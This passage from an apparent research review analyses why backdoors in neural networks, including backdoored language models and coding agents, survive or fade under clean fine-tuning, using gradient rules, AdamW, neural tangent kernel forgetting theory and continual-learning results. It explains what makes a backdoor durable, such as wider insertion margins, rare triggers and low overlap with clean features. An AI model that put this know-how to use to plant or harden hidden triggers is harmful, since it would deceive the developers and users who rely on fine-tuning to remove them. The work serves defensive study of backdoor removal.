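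If the backdoor's target is −1, its loss starts at exactly zero, so the first-order rule predicts no change in any of these cases. Suppose instead that insertion was incomplete and the target on the triggered input was −2. The backdoor loss is then 0.5 and its gradient is (1, 1). Training (1, 0) towards 3 gives a clean gradient of (−2, 0), so the inner product is −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the rule predicts that one step will raise the backdoor loss by 0.2. The actual rise is 0.22, and the extra 0.02 is Störk's curvature term.

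### Weight decay and Adam

Few developers fine-tune language models with plain gradient descent. Many use AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced as a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, a steady shrinking of every weight towards zero. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, write the update for a single weight, in the form that the major software libraries use, as

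$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where λ is the weight decay, m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both parts of the update could threaten a weight that plain gradient descent would leave alone.

Weight decay shrinks a weight even when its gradient is exactly zero, but far too slowly to erase a backdoor that clean data leave unchanged. The default decay in PyTorch's *AdamW* is 0.01. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, each step multiplies a weight with zero gradient by 1 − 0.0000002, so 3,000 steps shrink it by about 0.06%. Halving it would take about 3.5 million steps. Higher learning rates make little difference. In the fastest pirate-training runs, a decay of 0.01 would have shrunk a weight by only about 0.01% before the backdoor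 was gone. Zhan and colleagues used no weight decay in their reinforcement learning runs.

These figures depend on how the software applies the decay. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter start from, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction λ, rather than λ times the learning rate, so λ = 0.01 would wipe out an unused weight within a few thousand steps. An older practice adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. An unused weight has no other gradient, so the rescaling makes its steps much larger. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.05 would lose most of its value in 3,000 steps. Loshchilov and Hutter separated the decay from the gradient so that all weights shrink at the same relative rate.

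Adam's rescaling is the more serious complication. Kingma and Ba (2014) point out in *Adam* that multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant leaves its steps unchanged, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update. A weight with a tiny but consistent gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate at each step, as it would if the gradient were large.

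In the two-weight model, Adam removes most of the protection that w₂, the trigger's weight, had under plain gradient descent. On the input (1, 0.1), Adam moves both weights equally despite the tenfold difference in their gradients. If training settles where the model fits the example, both weights have risen by about 0.18, which is about nine times as far as w₂ moves under plain gradient descent. The triggered output is then −0.64 instead of −0.78.

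Adam does not turn every small gradient into a full-sized step. A gradient of exactly zero produces no movement, and one far below ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default, produces very little. If the gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, its running average stays close to zero and the steps shrink. Kingma and Ba also describe a weight whose gradient has been zero at every previous step. With their default settings, its first nonzero gradient can produce a step about three times the learning rate. A clean dataset that only occasionally activates a feature used by the trigger could therefore move that feature's weights more than their small average gradient would suggest.

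Adam can reverse the sign of the first-order effect. Suppose the clean gradient for two weights is (−2, 0.1) and the backdoor gradient is (1, 5). Their inner product is −1.5, so a plain gradient step weakens the backdoor. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same distance, which gives the second weight much more influence, so the step strengthens the backdoor. Predicting Adam's effect therefore requires taking the inner product of the backdoor gradient with Adam's rescaled update.

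### Measuring gradients in backdoored models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether gradients predict backdoor survival in language models. It compares two backdoors with different triggers, each with an attack success rate of 100% before fine-tuning on clean film-review data. The rate fell to 70% for the backdoor whose gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean gradient, and stayed at 100% for the one with a similarity of 0.60.

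The first-order rule predicts the ordering but not the sign. Under that rule, a positive similarity of 0.20 means clean training should have strengthened the first backdoor as well. One likely reason it didn't is that Cui and colleagues took gradients with respect to the vectors the model's last layer produces for each token, rather than the weights. A weight's gradient also depends on the input to that weight, which their measure leaves out. The similarity may also have changed during training. With only two backdoors, the comparison can't separate the effect of gradient similarity from other differences between the triggers.

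Zhan and colleagues ran a larger test on coding agents. They started from the same first-order rule, which gives the backdoor loss after a step as its initial value minus η times the inner product, and defined a measure for each part:

$$S=-\log\left(L_b+\epsilon\right),\qquad C=\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

S is the backdoor's strength, which is higher when the initial backdoor loss is lower. C is its gradient compatibility, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. To compute C, the inner product of the two gradients is divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. Without this division, C would be small for any well-trained backdoor, whatever the angle between the gradients, because a well-trained backdoor has a very small gradient.

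Compatibility was negative for the original backdoors in all three models, at −0.121 for the model with 3 billion weights, −0.079 for 7 billion and −0.135 for 30 billion. The rule therefore predicted that clean fine-tuning would weaken these backdoors, and it did. The 7-billion-weight model, whose compatibility was the least negative, kept the highest attack success rate, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

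To examine strength and compatibility separately, the researchers made variants of one backdoored model and gave each variant the same clean supervised fine-tuning at least twice. In one comparison, they kept compatibility close to zero and varied strength. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. In two other comparisons, they kept strength within a narrow range and varied compatibility. The success rate generally rose with compatibility, but not at every point.

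The first-order rule does not fully explain the effect of strength. The original backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002. A strength of 14 corresponds to a loss of less than 0.000001. Both losses are practically zero, so adding the same amount to each would give practically the same result.

A simple case shows why the difference could still matter. Suppose a model chooses between the backdoor's output and one alternative by picking whichever has the higher score, and let m be the backdoor output's score minus the alternative's. The usual loss for this choice is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large, so the strength is roughly m. The attack success rate stays at 100% until m falls to zero. If clean training lowers m by 12 on triggered inputs, it removes a backdoor with a strength of 11 but not one with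 a strength of 14. A real command contains many tokens, so the match is only rough, but the same reasoning would explain why backdoors with identical success rates differ in durability. Insertion training can keep widening the gap long after the success rate reaches 100%, which may be why longer insertion generally made the Llama backdoors harder to remove.

Zhan and colleagues caution that their analysis is local. It uses gradients at the weights where fine-tuning starts, and those gradients and the curvature effects can change over thousands of updates, so it doesn't predict the full course of fine-tuning or what reinforcement learning will do. They also measured compatibility on the same clean data they then used for fine-tuning, and a developer would rarely have that information before training a model. Because strength and compatibility both depend on the same weights, the researchers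 could separate them only approximately, and it is unclear how much each contributes on its own.

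## Theory of a whole training run: forgetting as overlap times error

The first-order rule covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and the gradients change along the way. If the network stays close to its starting weights, it behaves almost like a linear model, and the end point of training a linear model has an exact formula. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) justifies this approximation on the grounds that the weights of a pre-trained network usually move little during fine-tuning.

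### The network as a linear model

Let θ₀ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning. For weights θ close to θ₀, the output on any input x is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

Each entry of φ(x) is the derivative of the output on x with respect to one weight. Because φ(x) is the gradient of the output rather than of the loss, it doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. It plays the same role as the input features in an ordinary linear model.

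The overlap between two inputs is the inner product of their features, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). This function is the neural tangent kernel. If the overlap is zero, a small gradient step on one input leaves the output on the other unchanged.

Now suppose a developer trains on new inputs X with targets y. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs' features, so the total change is also such a combination, with one coefficient per example. At the end of training, the coefficients must make every output match its target. That requirement is a set of linear equations, and solving it gives the change in output on any input x:

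$$\Delta f(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,r,\qquad r=y-f(X;\theta_0)$$

The row k(x, X) contains the overlap of x with each new example. The matrix K contains the overlaps of the new examples with one another, and its inverse prevents a thousand near-copies of one example from counting a thousand times. The last factor, r, is the residual, the difference between the new examples' targets and what the model already outputs.

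With a single training example x₁, the formula reduces to the residual times k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁). It is exact for the two-weight model, whose features are its inputs. The training input (1, 0.1) has an overlap of 1.1 with the triggered input (1, 1) and 1.01 with itself. The residual is 0.2, so the triggered output rises by about 0.22, as in the earlier table.

### From forgetting to backdoors

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to study networks that learn one task after another. It defines forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in output on the old task's inputs. The overlap matrix compares the main directions of the old task's features with those of the new task's. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so 1 means a shared direction and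 0 means no overlap. If the matrix or the residual is zero, the network forgets nothing. The changes from successive tasks are added before squaring, so a later task can cancel forgetting caused by an earlier one.

In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) apply this analysis to backdoors. A backdoored model already gives the right answer on most clean data, so clean fine-tuning starts with a small residual. They conclude that this fine-tuning changes the model little and may leave the backdoor in place. This extends the missing-gradient explanation to a whole training run.

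A small residual can still produce a large change, because the inverse of K can magnify it. In the earlier example, the clean inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) each have a target of 1, and their residuals start at 0 and 0.2. Fitting both raises the triggered output from −1 to 1.

Doan and colleagues penalise movement away from the starting weights, which replaces K with K + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.1, the triggered output in this example rises by only 0.19, so the backdoor survives, as it does when training stops early.

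Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the residual on VGG-16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the network on 50,000 images, 2,500 of which carried a polygon as the trigger. It reached 92% accuracy on clean images and a 99% attack success rate. They then retrained it in ten separate runs, each a single pass over 1,000 clean images in batches of 256, or about four updates. The number of images with randomly chosen wrong labels increased by 100 from one run to the next, from 100 in the first run to all 1,000 in the last.

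As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and attack success both fell almost to zero, with attack success falling slightly faster. Wrong labels increase the residual without changing the images, so the experiment isolates the effect of the labels well. It is weaker evidence about the backdoor in particular, because with the most wrong labels the network classified almost nothing correctly.

Another of their results shows that a small residual only partly protects a backdoor. They continued training a backdoored ResNet-18, another image classifier, on correctly labelled clean images amounting to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Afterwards, the gap between accuracy and attack success was about 40% of the original accuracy. Accuracy started at 96.5%, so unless accuracy rose, the attack success rate must have fallen from 100% to 58% or lower. The backdoor still worked on many images.

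### A large error can leave the backdoor stronger

Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem that random wrong labels maximise forgetting on every input, triggered or not. Their proof shows only that upper and lower bounds on forgetting grow with the squared length of the residual, and it assumes that the matrices of overlaps are symmetric and invertible. A matrix of overlaps between triggered inputs and clean training inputs need not be either. In the two-weight model, the training input (1, −1) has no overlap with the triggered input (1, 1), so training on it would leave the triggered output at −1 whatever the target.

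Squaring the change also hides its direction. Suppose the developer trains the clean input (1, 0) towards −3. The residual is −4, and the triggered output falls from −1 to −5. If the target is 3 instead, the residual is 2 and the triggered output rises to 1, which removes the backdoor behaviour. The target of −3 causes four times as much forgetting by the squared definition, but it strengthens the backdoor, and the model loses its correct answer on the clean input.

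Something similar happens in real classifiers. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored networks to maximise their error on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, until accuracy on those images fell to chance. In the example they visualised, the network's response to the trigger was almost unchanged. The damaged networks also tended to give clean images the backdoor's label. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) reports that maximising error on clean images lowered accuracy while attack success stayed high. Maximising error on random noise lowered both at first, but after more steps accuracy was low and attack success was high.

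Maximising error sets no target for the output, so the end-point formula doesn't apply. But each step's effect on a triggered image still depends on that image's overlap with the clean images and on the direction of the push. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of substantial overlap, as the neurons whose weights changed most when error was maximised on clean images also tended to change most when it was maximised on triggered images. Maximising error on clean images increased these neurons' activation in response to the trigger, while maximising it on triggered images reduced that activation. The backdoor therefore seems to have survived the training on clean images because that training pushed shared neurons in a direction that favoured the backdoor, not because it missed them.

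The linear model suggests why random wrong labels weakened the backdoor in *Selective Amnesia*. Suppose the trigger makes a ten-class network output "airplane". With wrong labels, a real airplane is never labelled "airplane", so its desired airplane score drops from 1 to 0. For every other photograph, "airplane" is one of nine possible wrong labels, so the desired airplane score rises from 0 to 1/9 on average. If the classes are equally common, these residuals average to zero over the whole dataset. Setting aside the correction from the inverse of K, a triggered image loses its airplane score only if it overlaps more with real airplanes than with the other photographs. This greater overlap is plausible in the later layers, because the network already classifies both triggered images and real airplanes as airplanes.

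*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* uses the same linear theory to derive a condition for complete removal, in which the repaired network matches a never-backdoored one on both clean and triggered inputs. The features of the training examples must be parallel to the weight change that created the backdoor and perpendicular to the one that taught the clean task, and training must reverse the backdoor's weight change. In the two-weight model, the ideal training input is (0, 1), the trigger alone, with a target of 0. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such example. The condition can also be impossible to meet exactly, because the clean task and the backdoor can rely on overlapping directions.

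### Forgetting the backdoor without reviving it

A network that mislabels everything is useless, so *Selective Amnesia* adds a recovery stage that trains the network on correctly labelled clean images. For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 others for recovery. Across four network designs and two kinds of backdoor, accuracy ended within two percentage points of its original value, while attack success fell from about 100% to between 1% and 4%.

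They argue that recovery restores the old outputs only on inputs that overlap with the recovery images. Triggered images overlap with them very little, so the backdoor stays forgotten. But the forgetting stage also used clean images, with wrong labels. If triggered images overlap so little with clean ones, training on those wrong labels should hardly have disturbed the backdoor.

We can make this tension exact by supposing that both stages use the same images and train until the network fits them. The changes in output on a triggered input x are then

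$$k(x,X)K^{-1}(y_{\text{wrong}}-f_0)+k(x,X)K^{-1}(y_{\text{right}}-y_{\text{wrong}})=k(x,X)K^{-1}(y_{\text{right}}-f_0)$$

where f₀ is the network's original output on the clean images. The wrong labels cancel, so the two stages together have exactly the same effect as ordinary clean fine-tuning. If that wouldn't have removed the backdoor, wrong labels followed by right ones won't either.

This cancellation happened in the two-weight model when the target for (1, 0) changed to 3 and then back to 1. The backdoor disappeared and then returned, much as the Llama backdoors returned when the pirate models learned to talk normally again.

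In *Selective Amnesia*, the two stages used different images, so the cancellation may be incomplete. Some of the forgetting survives if it changed the weights in directions that the recovery images' features don't cover and the triggered output depends on those directions. Both conditions can hold, but the theory doesn't show that they do. The recovery set was also 100 times larger than the forgetting set and drawn from the same kind of data, which makes uncovered directions less likely.

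I think a more likely explanation is that the wrong labels changed the features themselves, which are fixed in the linear theory. Zhu and colleagues compared VGG-16's internal representations before and after the forgetting stage and found little change in the early layers but larger changes towards the output. The recovery stage then had to repair the later layers using clean images, which don't train the network to reconnect the trigger to its target class. Pirate training may have altered Llama's style without disrupting its later layers as badly. The two studies also differ in their models, backdoors and training methods, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

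Backdoors that share more features with clean images should be easier to disrupt, but also easier to revive during recovery. A partial test comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tried an attack designed to make the network represent triggered and clean images similarly. Its success rate fell from about 98% to about 22% after both stages. A different attack, tested with recovery sets of the same size, ended at 7% to 9%. Because these rates were measured after both stages, the higher one could reflect either revival or incomplete forgetting.

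Zhu and colleagues call their method suppression because the early layers may keep traces of the backdoor. In their tests, the backdoor returned with a success rate of at least 89% when more than 4% of 10,000 later fine-tuning images carried the trigger. This is weak evidence for hidden traces, because 400 triggered images might teach the backdoor to a network that never had it. In their VGG-16 experiment, triggers in 5% of the training images were enough to insert a backdoor.

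Training on random labels can also destroy performance on the clean task and leave the backdoor working. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, used this to find poisoned images in a dataset. They trained a network on the whole dataset and a small set of randomly labelled clean images, which they weighted much more heavily. The network stopped fitting most of the clean images in the dataset but still fitted the poisoned ones, so they could identify the poisoned images by checking which ones it still fitted.

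They also proved a version of this result for a linear model with two classes. Each class and the trigger has its own block of features, and all the features contain random noise. Every label in the small clean set is flipped. The correct and flipped labels pull the class features in opposite directions and roughly cancel, but nothing opposes the way the poisoned examples pull the trigger's features. At a suitable point in training, the model is therefore very likely to be wrong on clean examples and right on poisoned ones.

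The proof shows that a model can forget its clean task without forgetting its backdoor when triggered examples in the later training keep reinforcing the backdoor. It therefore doesn't contradict *Selective Amnesia*, where the later training had no triggered examples, and it doesn't explain why a backdoor survives without them. It also assumes that the trigger has separate features, and Qi and colleagues caution that it gives no guarantee for deep networks.

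### Where fixed features fail

The formula assumes that φ(x) stays the same throughout training. This assumption holds best for very wide networks, in which each weight needs to move only slightly. Doan and colleagues checked it by measuring how the kernel changed from task to task. The kernel stopped changing after the first task when the tasks were made from CIFAR photographs, but kept changing at a steady rate when they were made from handwritten digits, so the assumption can fail even on simple data.

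The formula also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the model gives to the correct token, and with Adam, which rescales the gradient. Overlap and residual still affect each step, but the formula no longer gives the end point of training.

The Llama results on learning rate are especially hard to explain with the linear account. The formula doesn't include the learning rate. Even if training stops early, the linear model's progress depends only on the learning rate times the number of steps, provided the steps are small. Pirate training didn't follow that rule. Larger steps may have changed the features, or Adam may have changed the path the weights took during training.

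A linear model can also produce a backdoor that disappears and then returns during the same clean training, even though its features don't change. The two-weight model does this when trained on (1, 0) with a target of 3 and (1, 0.1) with a target of 2.6. Gradient descent first fits what the two examples have in common, raising w₁ to about 2.9 and barely changing w₂. The triggered output rises from −1 to about 1, so the backdoor behaviour disappears. Gradient descent then fits the small difference between the examples, far more slowly. This moves w₂ from about −1.9 to −4, and the triggered output returns to −1.

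The clean loss falls throughout, and no training example is a triggered input. The backdoor returns because the clean data contain a little of the trigger feature, and fitting them makes the weight on that feature more negative. Some of the Llama backdoors may have returned for a similar reason, but this wouldn't explain the runs in which the training loss spiked as the backdoor returned.

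## Continual-learning experiments: does similarity between inputs predict forgetting?

According to the linear theory, training on new inputs changes a network's output on old ones only where the two overlap. Continual-learning researchers have tested this without backdoors. They train a network on task A, then on task B, and measure how much worse it gets at A. They vary B to see whether forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are. These networks also change their features as they learn, which the linear theory doesn't allow for.

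### Forgetting in image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two tasks of five. They trained three kinds of image classifier on task A and then on task B, usually for 30 passes over the data each. The tasks shared all layers except the output layer, which was separate for each task. After training on task B, accuracy on task A fell from 87% to 48% in DenseNet, from 77% to 59% in ResNet and from 80% to 59% in VGG.

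Most of the forgetting came from changes in the later layers. The early layers represented images in much the same way before and after training on task B, while the layers near the output changed a lot. When the researchers reset the later layers to their values from before task B, accuracy on task A rose significantly. Resetting the same number of early layers helped much less.

The networks had also kept most of what they needed for task A. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations after the network had forgotten the task. It reached 80% accuracy for DenseNet, 76% for ResNet and 79% for VGG, compared with 42% to 54% on activations from untrained networks. A network can therefore stop performing a task while still computing features that could be used to solve it. Something similar could explain the Llama backdoors that came back after pirate training,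 if the models still recognised the tag and had only stopped acting on it.

Two of the experiments on similarity seemed to contradict each other. In one, the network learned to tell apart two animals or two objects, then learned a new pair, and it forgot less when both pairs were of the same kind. In the other, the network first learned two animals and two objects together, then learned a new pair, and it forgot less about the classes that were unlike the new pair.

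Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network had learned to distinguish. A network trained only on animals has not learned to represent objects differently, so it represents all the images fairly similarly. A network trained on both kinds at once learns to represent them differently, so later training on one kind causes less forgetting of the other. To test this, they added a third category to task A, using images from classes that were in neither task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it could reduce forgetting.

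They then varied similarity directly by blending the images and labels of task A with those of a very different task. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

Their analytic model explains why. It freezes the network's features after task A and lets task B train only the last layer. One training step then changes the output on an old input x by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

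where x′ runs over the new training examples and Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the two inputs' features. This is overlap times error again, as in the kernel formula. If the tasks have nothing in common, the overlap is zero and the network forgets nothing. If they are identical, the overlap is large, but the network already gives the right answers and has little error left to correct. Forgetting is worst in between, where there is a good deal of both.

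The researchers also rotated the features of task B until they barely overlapped with those of task A. The last layer's weights still changed substantially during training on B, but the network no longer forgot A. In the two-weight model, orthogonal gradients protected the backdoor in the same way.

### Reusing a busy unit or recruiting an idle one

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same pattern in a model where they could set the similarity between tasks exactly. A small fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Switching to a new teacher gives the student a new task. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so the student had room for both tasks. Task similarity was the cosine between the two teachers' input weights. The student forgot most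 at intermediate similarity and relatively little when the teachers were identical or unrelated.

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced what happened to the two hidden units. After the first task, the network relied almost entirely on one unit and barely used the other. If the second task was unrelated, training mostly recruited the little-used unit and left the heavily used one alone. If the second task was nearly the same as the first, training reused the heavily used unit, which needed little adjustment. At intermediate similarity, training partly recruited the little-used unit and partly reused the other. The heavily used unit was useful enough for the new task that training changed it, and those changes made it worse at the old task.

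They found signs of the same trade-off in a network trained on pictures of clothing. They measured each hidden unit's importance by switching it off and recording how much the error rose. One or two units dominated the first task, and the more alike the tasks were, the more the second task relied on the same units.

This suggests that a backdoor would be more likely to survive clean fine-tuning if it used different units from the ones fine-tuning modifies. But fine-tuning might recruit the backdoor's units because they are idle on clean data. The student's idle unit had small weights and a smooth activation function, so it still received a gradient from the new task. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every clean example gets no gradient from clean data, so fine-tuning can't recruit it directly. Changes in earlier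 layers could still make it active on clean data, and it would then receive gradients.

### Similar inputs with different answers

Tasks can be alike in the features they use or in the answers they attach to those features. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separated the two in a linear network. The feature correlation ρₐ measures how similarly the two tasks present their inputs, and the readout correlation ρ_b measures how similar the correct outputs are. After training on both tasks in turn, the network's expected retention of the first is

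$$R=1-\rho_a^2\left(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1\right)$$

A value of 1 means the network has forgotten nothing, 0 means it is no better at the first task than before any training, and a negative value means it is worse than before any training.

| Readout correlation | Retention at feature correlation 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | −1 |

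When the readouts are identical, the amount forgotten, 1 − R, is the square of ρₐ(1 − ρₐ), where ρₐ is the similarity between the tasks' features. The first factor, the overlap, grows with similarity, while the second, the error, shrinks. Forgetting therefore peaks at ρₐ = 0.5, where the network loses only about 6%. When the readout correlation is below about 0.94, forgetting keeps growing as the features become more alike. The network forgets most when it must give unrelated answers to the same features.

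Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion for deep, very wide networks. In a simplified version of their theory, the error on the first task after learning the second is twice the difference between how much the tasks rely on the same features and how similar their rules are for using those features. To test this, they made pairs of tasks that shared some CIFAR-100 images and gave some of those images opposite labels. Forgetting followed this difference and did not depend on the overall overlap between the inputs. Two prompts could therefore share most of their text and still interfere little, if the shared text had little influence on either answer.

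Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), networks learned six tasks in a row, and they forgot steadily more of the first task as the last task shared fewer classes with it. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found no statistically significant effect of similarity in a hundred trials of a reinforcement learner moving around graphs. That learner stored a separate value for each action in each state in a table, so it had no shared hidden features, and the result may have little bearing on neural networks.

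Language models provide some evidence too. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took test questions with negative gradient similarity, which the first-order rule associates with interference, ranked them by the size of the similarity, and compared the top and bottom thirds. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, 137 of the forgotten general-knowledge questions were in the top third and 4 were in the bottom third. For medical questions, the numbers were 113 and 37. Gradient overlap therefore seems to predict which knowledge a language model loses. But a gradient depends on the model's error as well as its features, so the result doesn't show whether similar inputs alone would cause forgetting.

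### Context signals

If forgetting comes from shared units, one remedy is to give each task different units. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, did this with a signal that identified the current task. For each task, they chose 80% of the hidden units at random and set their outputs to zero, using the same choice in training and testing. Any two tasks then shared about a fifth of their active units. A weight between the two hidden layers matters only if the units at both ends are active, so any two tasks shared about 4% of the weights they used between those layers.

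The network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 100 versions of the same dataset, each with its pixels scrambled differently. It could reach 98.5% accuracy on any one version. Some networks also used synaptic intelligence, a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Method | Mean accuracy after 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.1% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% |
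| Synaptic intelligence alone | 82.3% |
| Synaptic intelligence with a trainable context signal | 89.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence with gating | 95.4% |

Gating alone gave a mean accuracy of 97.1% over the first ten tasks, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. Over many more tasks, the damage from even a small overlap accumulated.

In Hiratani's linear model, random gating multiplies the feature correlation by the fraction of units left on. Leaving a fifth of them on raises worst-case retention from −1 to 0.96. Gating could therefore protect a behaviour even when another task gives completely different answers to the same inputs.

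A trigger resembles a context signal because it is present whenever the backdoor behaviour is wanted and absent during clean fine-tuning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that methods of this kind often assume the network always knows which context it is in. A backdoored model gets that information from the prompt. But nobody assigns separate units to the trigger, so the model has to learn any gating when the backdoor is inserted. The trigger is therefore more like the trainable context signal, which helped Masse and colleagues' networks less than gating did.

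Mixed training may make a learned cue better at preventing forgetting. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a network learned two tasks from interleaved examples, with a cue showing which task applied. The cue silenced some hidden units, so the network developed a separate group of units for each task. When the researchers set up this kind of gating by hand and trained the tasks one after the other, the network no longer forgot the first. Backdoor insertion also often mixes triggered and clean examples, so it could produce similar gating.

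In the two-weight model, the effect of clean training on triggered inputs depends on whether the trigger switches off ordinary features or only adds new ones. The weights start at (1, −2), and training on the clean input (1, 0) with a target of 3 raises w₁ from 1 to 3.

| Triggered input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), ordinary feature unchanged | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 5), stronger trigger feature | −9 | −7 |
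| (0.1, 1), ordinary feature mostly switched off | −1.9 | −1.7 |

Clean training raises the stronger trigger's output by 2, the same as for the original trigger. The backdoor survives only because the output started far enough below zero. Switching off most of the ordinary feature reduces the increase to 0.2. Clean training can therefore still weaken a backdoor through the ordinary features, even when the trigger has strong features of its own.

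### What this predicts for backdoors

The task pairs in these experiments differ from a backdoor in several ways that affect the prediction. Most importantly, the network learns task B only after task A, whereas a backdoored model usually learns its clean and triggered behaviours together. The backdoored model may therefore have little error left to correct on clean data. Pirate training is closer to learning a new task B, but much clean fine-tuning is closer to practising half of task A again, so we should expect it to cause less forgetting than these experiments show.

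Learning both behaviours together also pushes the model to represent triggered and clean prompts differently, much as the classifier trained on animals and objects together learned to separate them. Two prompts that look almost identical to a person may then have quite different representations inside the network.

The peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity probably doesn't carry over to backdoors. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting when they also have similar answers, but a triggered prompt and its clean version have very different answers by design. For a given error on the clean data, I expect a backdoor to fade faster the more its relevant features overlap with those of clean prompts, even when the overlap is already high.

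The overlap between triggered and ordinary prompts is unlikely to be zero, because a triggered prompt usually contains a whole ordinary prompt. If the model used the same features for both, a backdoor would be close to Hiratani's worst case, and any clean training with a substantial error should damage it quickly. Backdoors that survive such training may use features that overlap less than the text does, or they may be strong enough to withstand the damage.

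A rare trigger should be forgotten more slowly than one made of common words, because clean text will seldom activate the features that recognise it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) gives a similar explanation but adds that fine-tuning still changes the connections inside the network, which could erase the backdoor. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) found that larger clean datasets weakened backdoors more, as we would expect if more varied text overlaps more with the trigger.

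How common a trigger's individual words are may not determine how much later training affects it. A model could learn a feature for an unusual combination of common words, and ordinary text would rarely activate that feature. It could also treat a rare word much like other rare words, and then training on those would affect the trigger too. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the response to near-miss phrases faded faster than the response to the real trigger. This may be because the near-miss phrases overlapped more with the later training data, but they didn't measure the overlap.

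### The missing test

The most direct test would apply the same clean fine-tuning to models whose backdoors differ in how much the internal representations of triggered and clean inputs overlap, then compare how well the backdoors survive. No published experiment seems to have done this while controlling for the other causes of survival.

The closest work is on image classifiers. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 14 kinds of backdoor against 12 defences. They also scored each backdoor for orthogonality, which is high when learning the backdoor and learning the clean task change the weights in unrelated directions. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, the two directions tend to be nearly orthogonal, but some backdoors overlap considerably with the clean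 task. Existing defences were particularly weak against those backdoors.

This may still be consistent with the forgetting explanation, even though that explanation predicts that backdoors with more overlap should be easier to remove. Overlap could make a backdoor easier to forget but also harder to find, because many defences reconstruct the trigger or prune neurons that respond to it, and both are harder when the backdoor shares features with ordinary inputs. Results that combine many defences can't separate these effects.

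Other results are only partly relevant. In *Selective Amnesia*, the attack designed to increase overlap kept a higher success rate than another attack, but the recovery stage may have revived the backdoor. Cui et al. and Zhan et al. linked backdoor survival in language models to gradient alignment, but two backdoors can have the same alignment for different reasons. For example, one may use separate features while the other uses shared features whose effects cancel.

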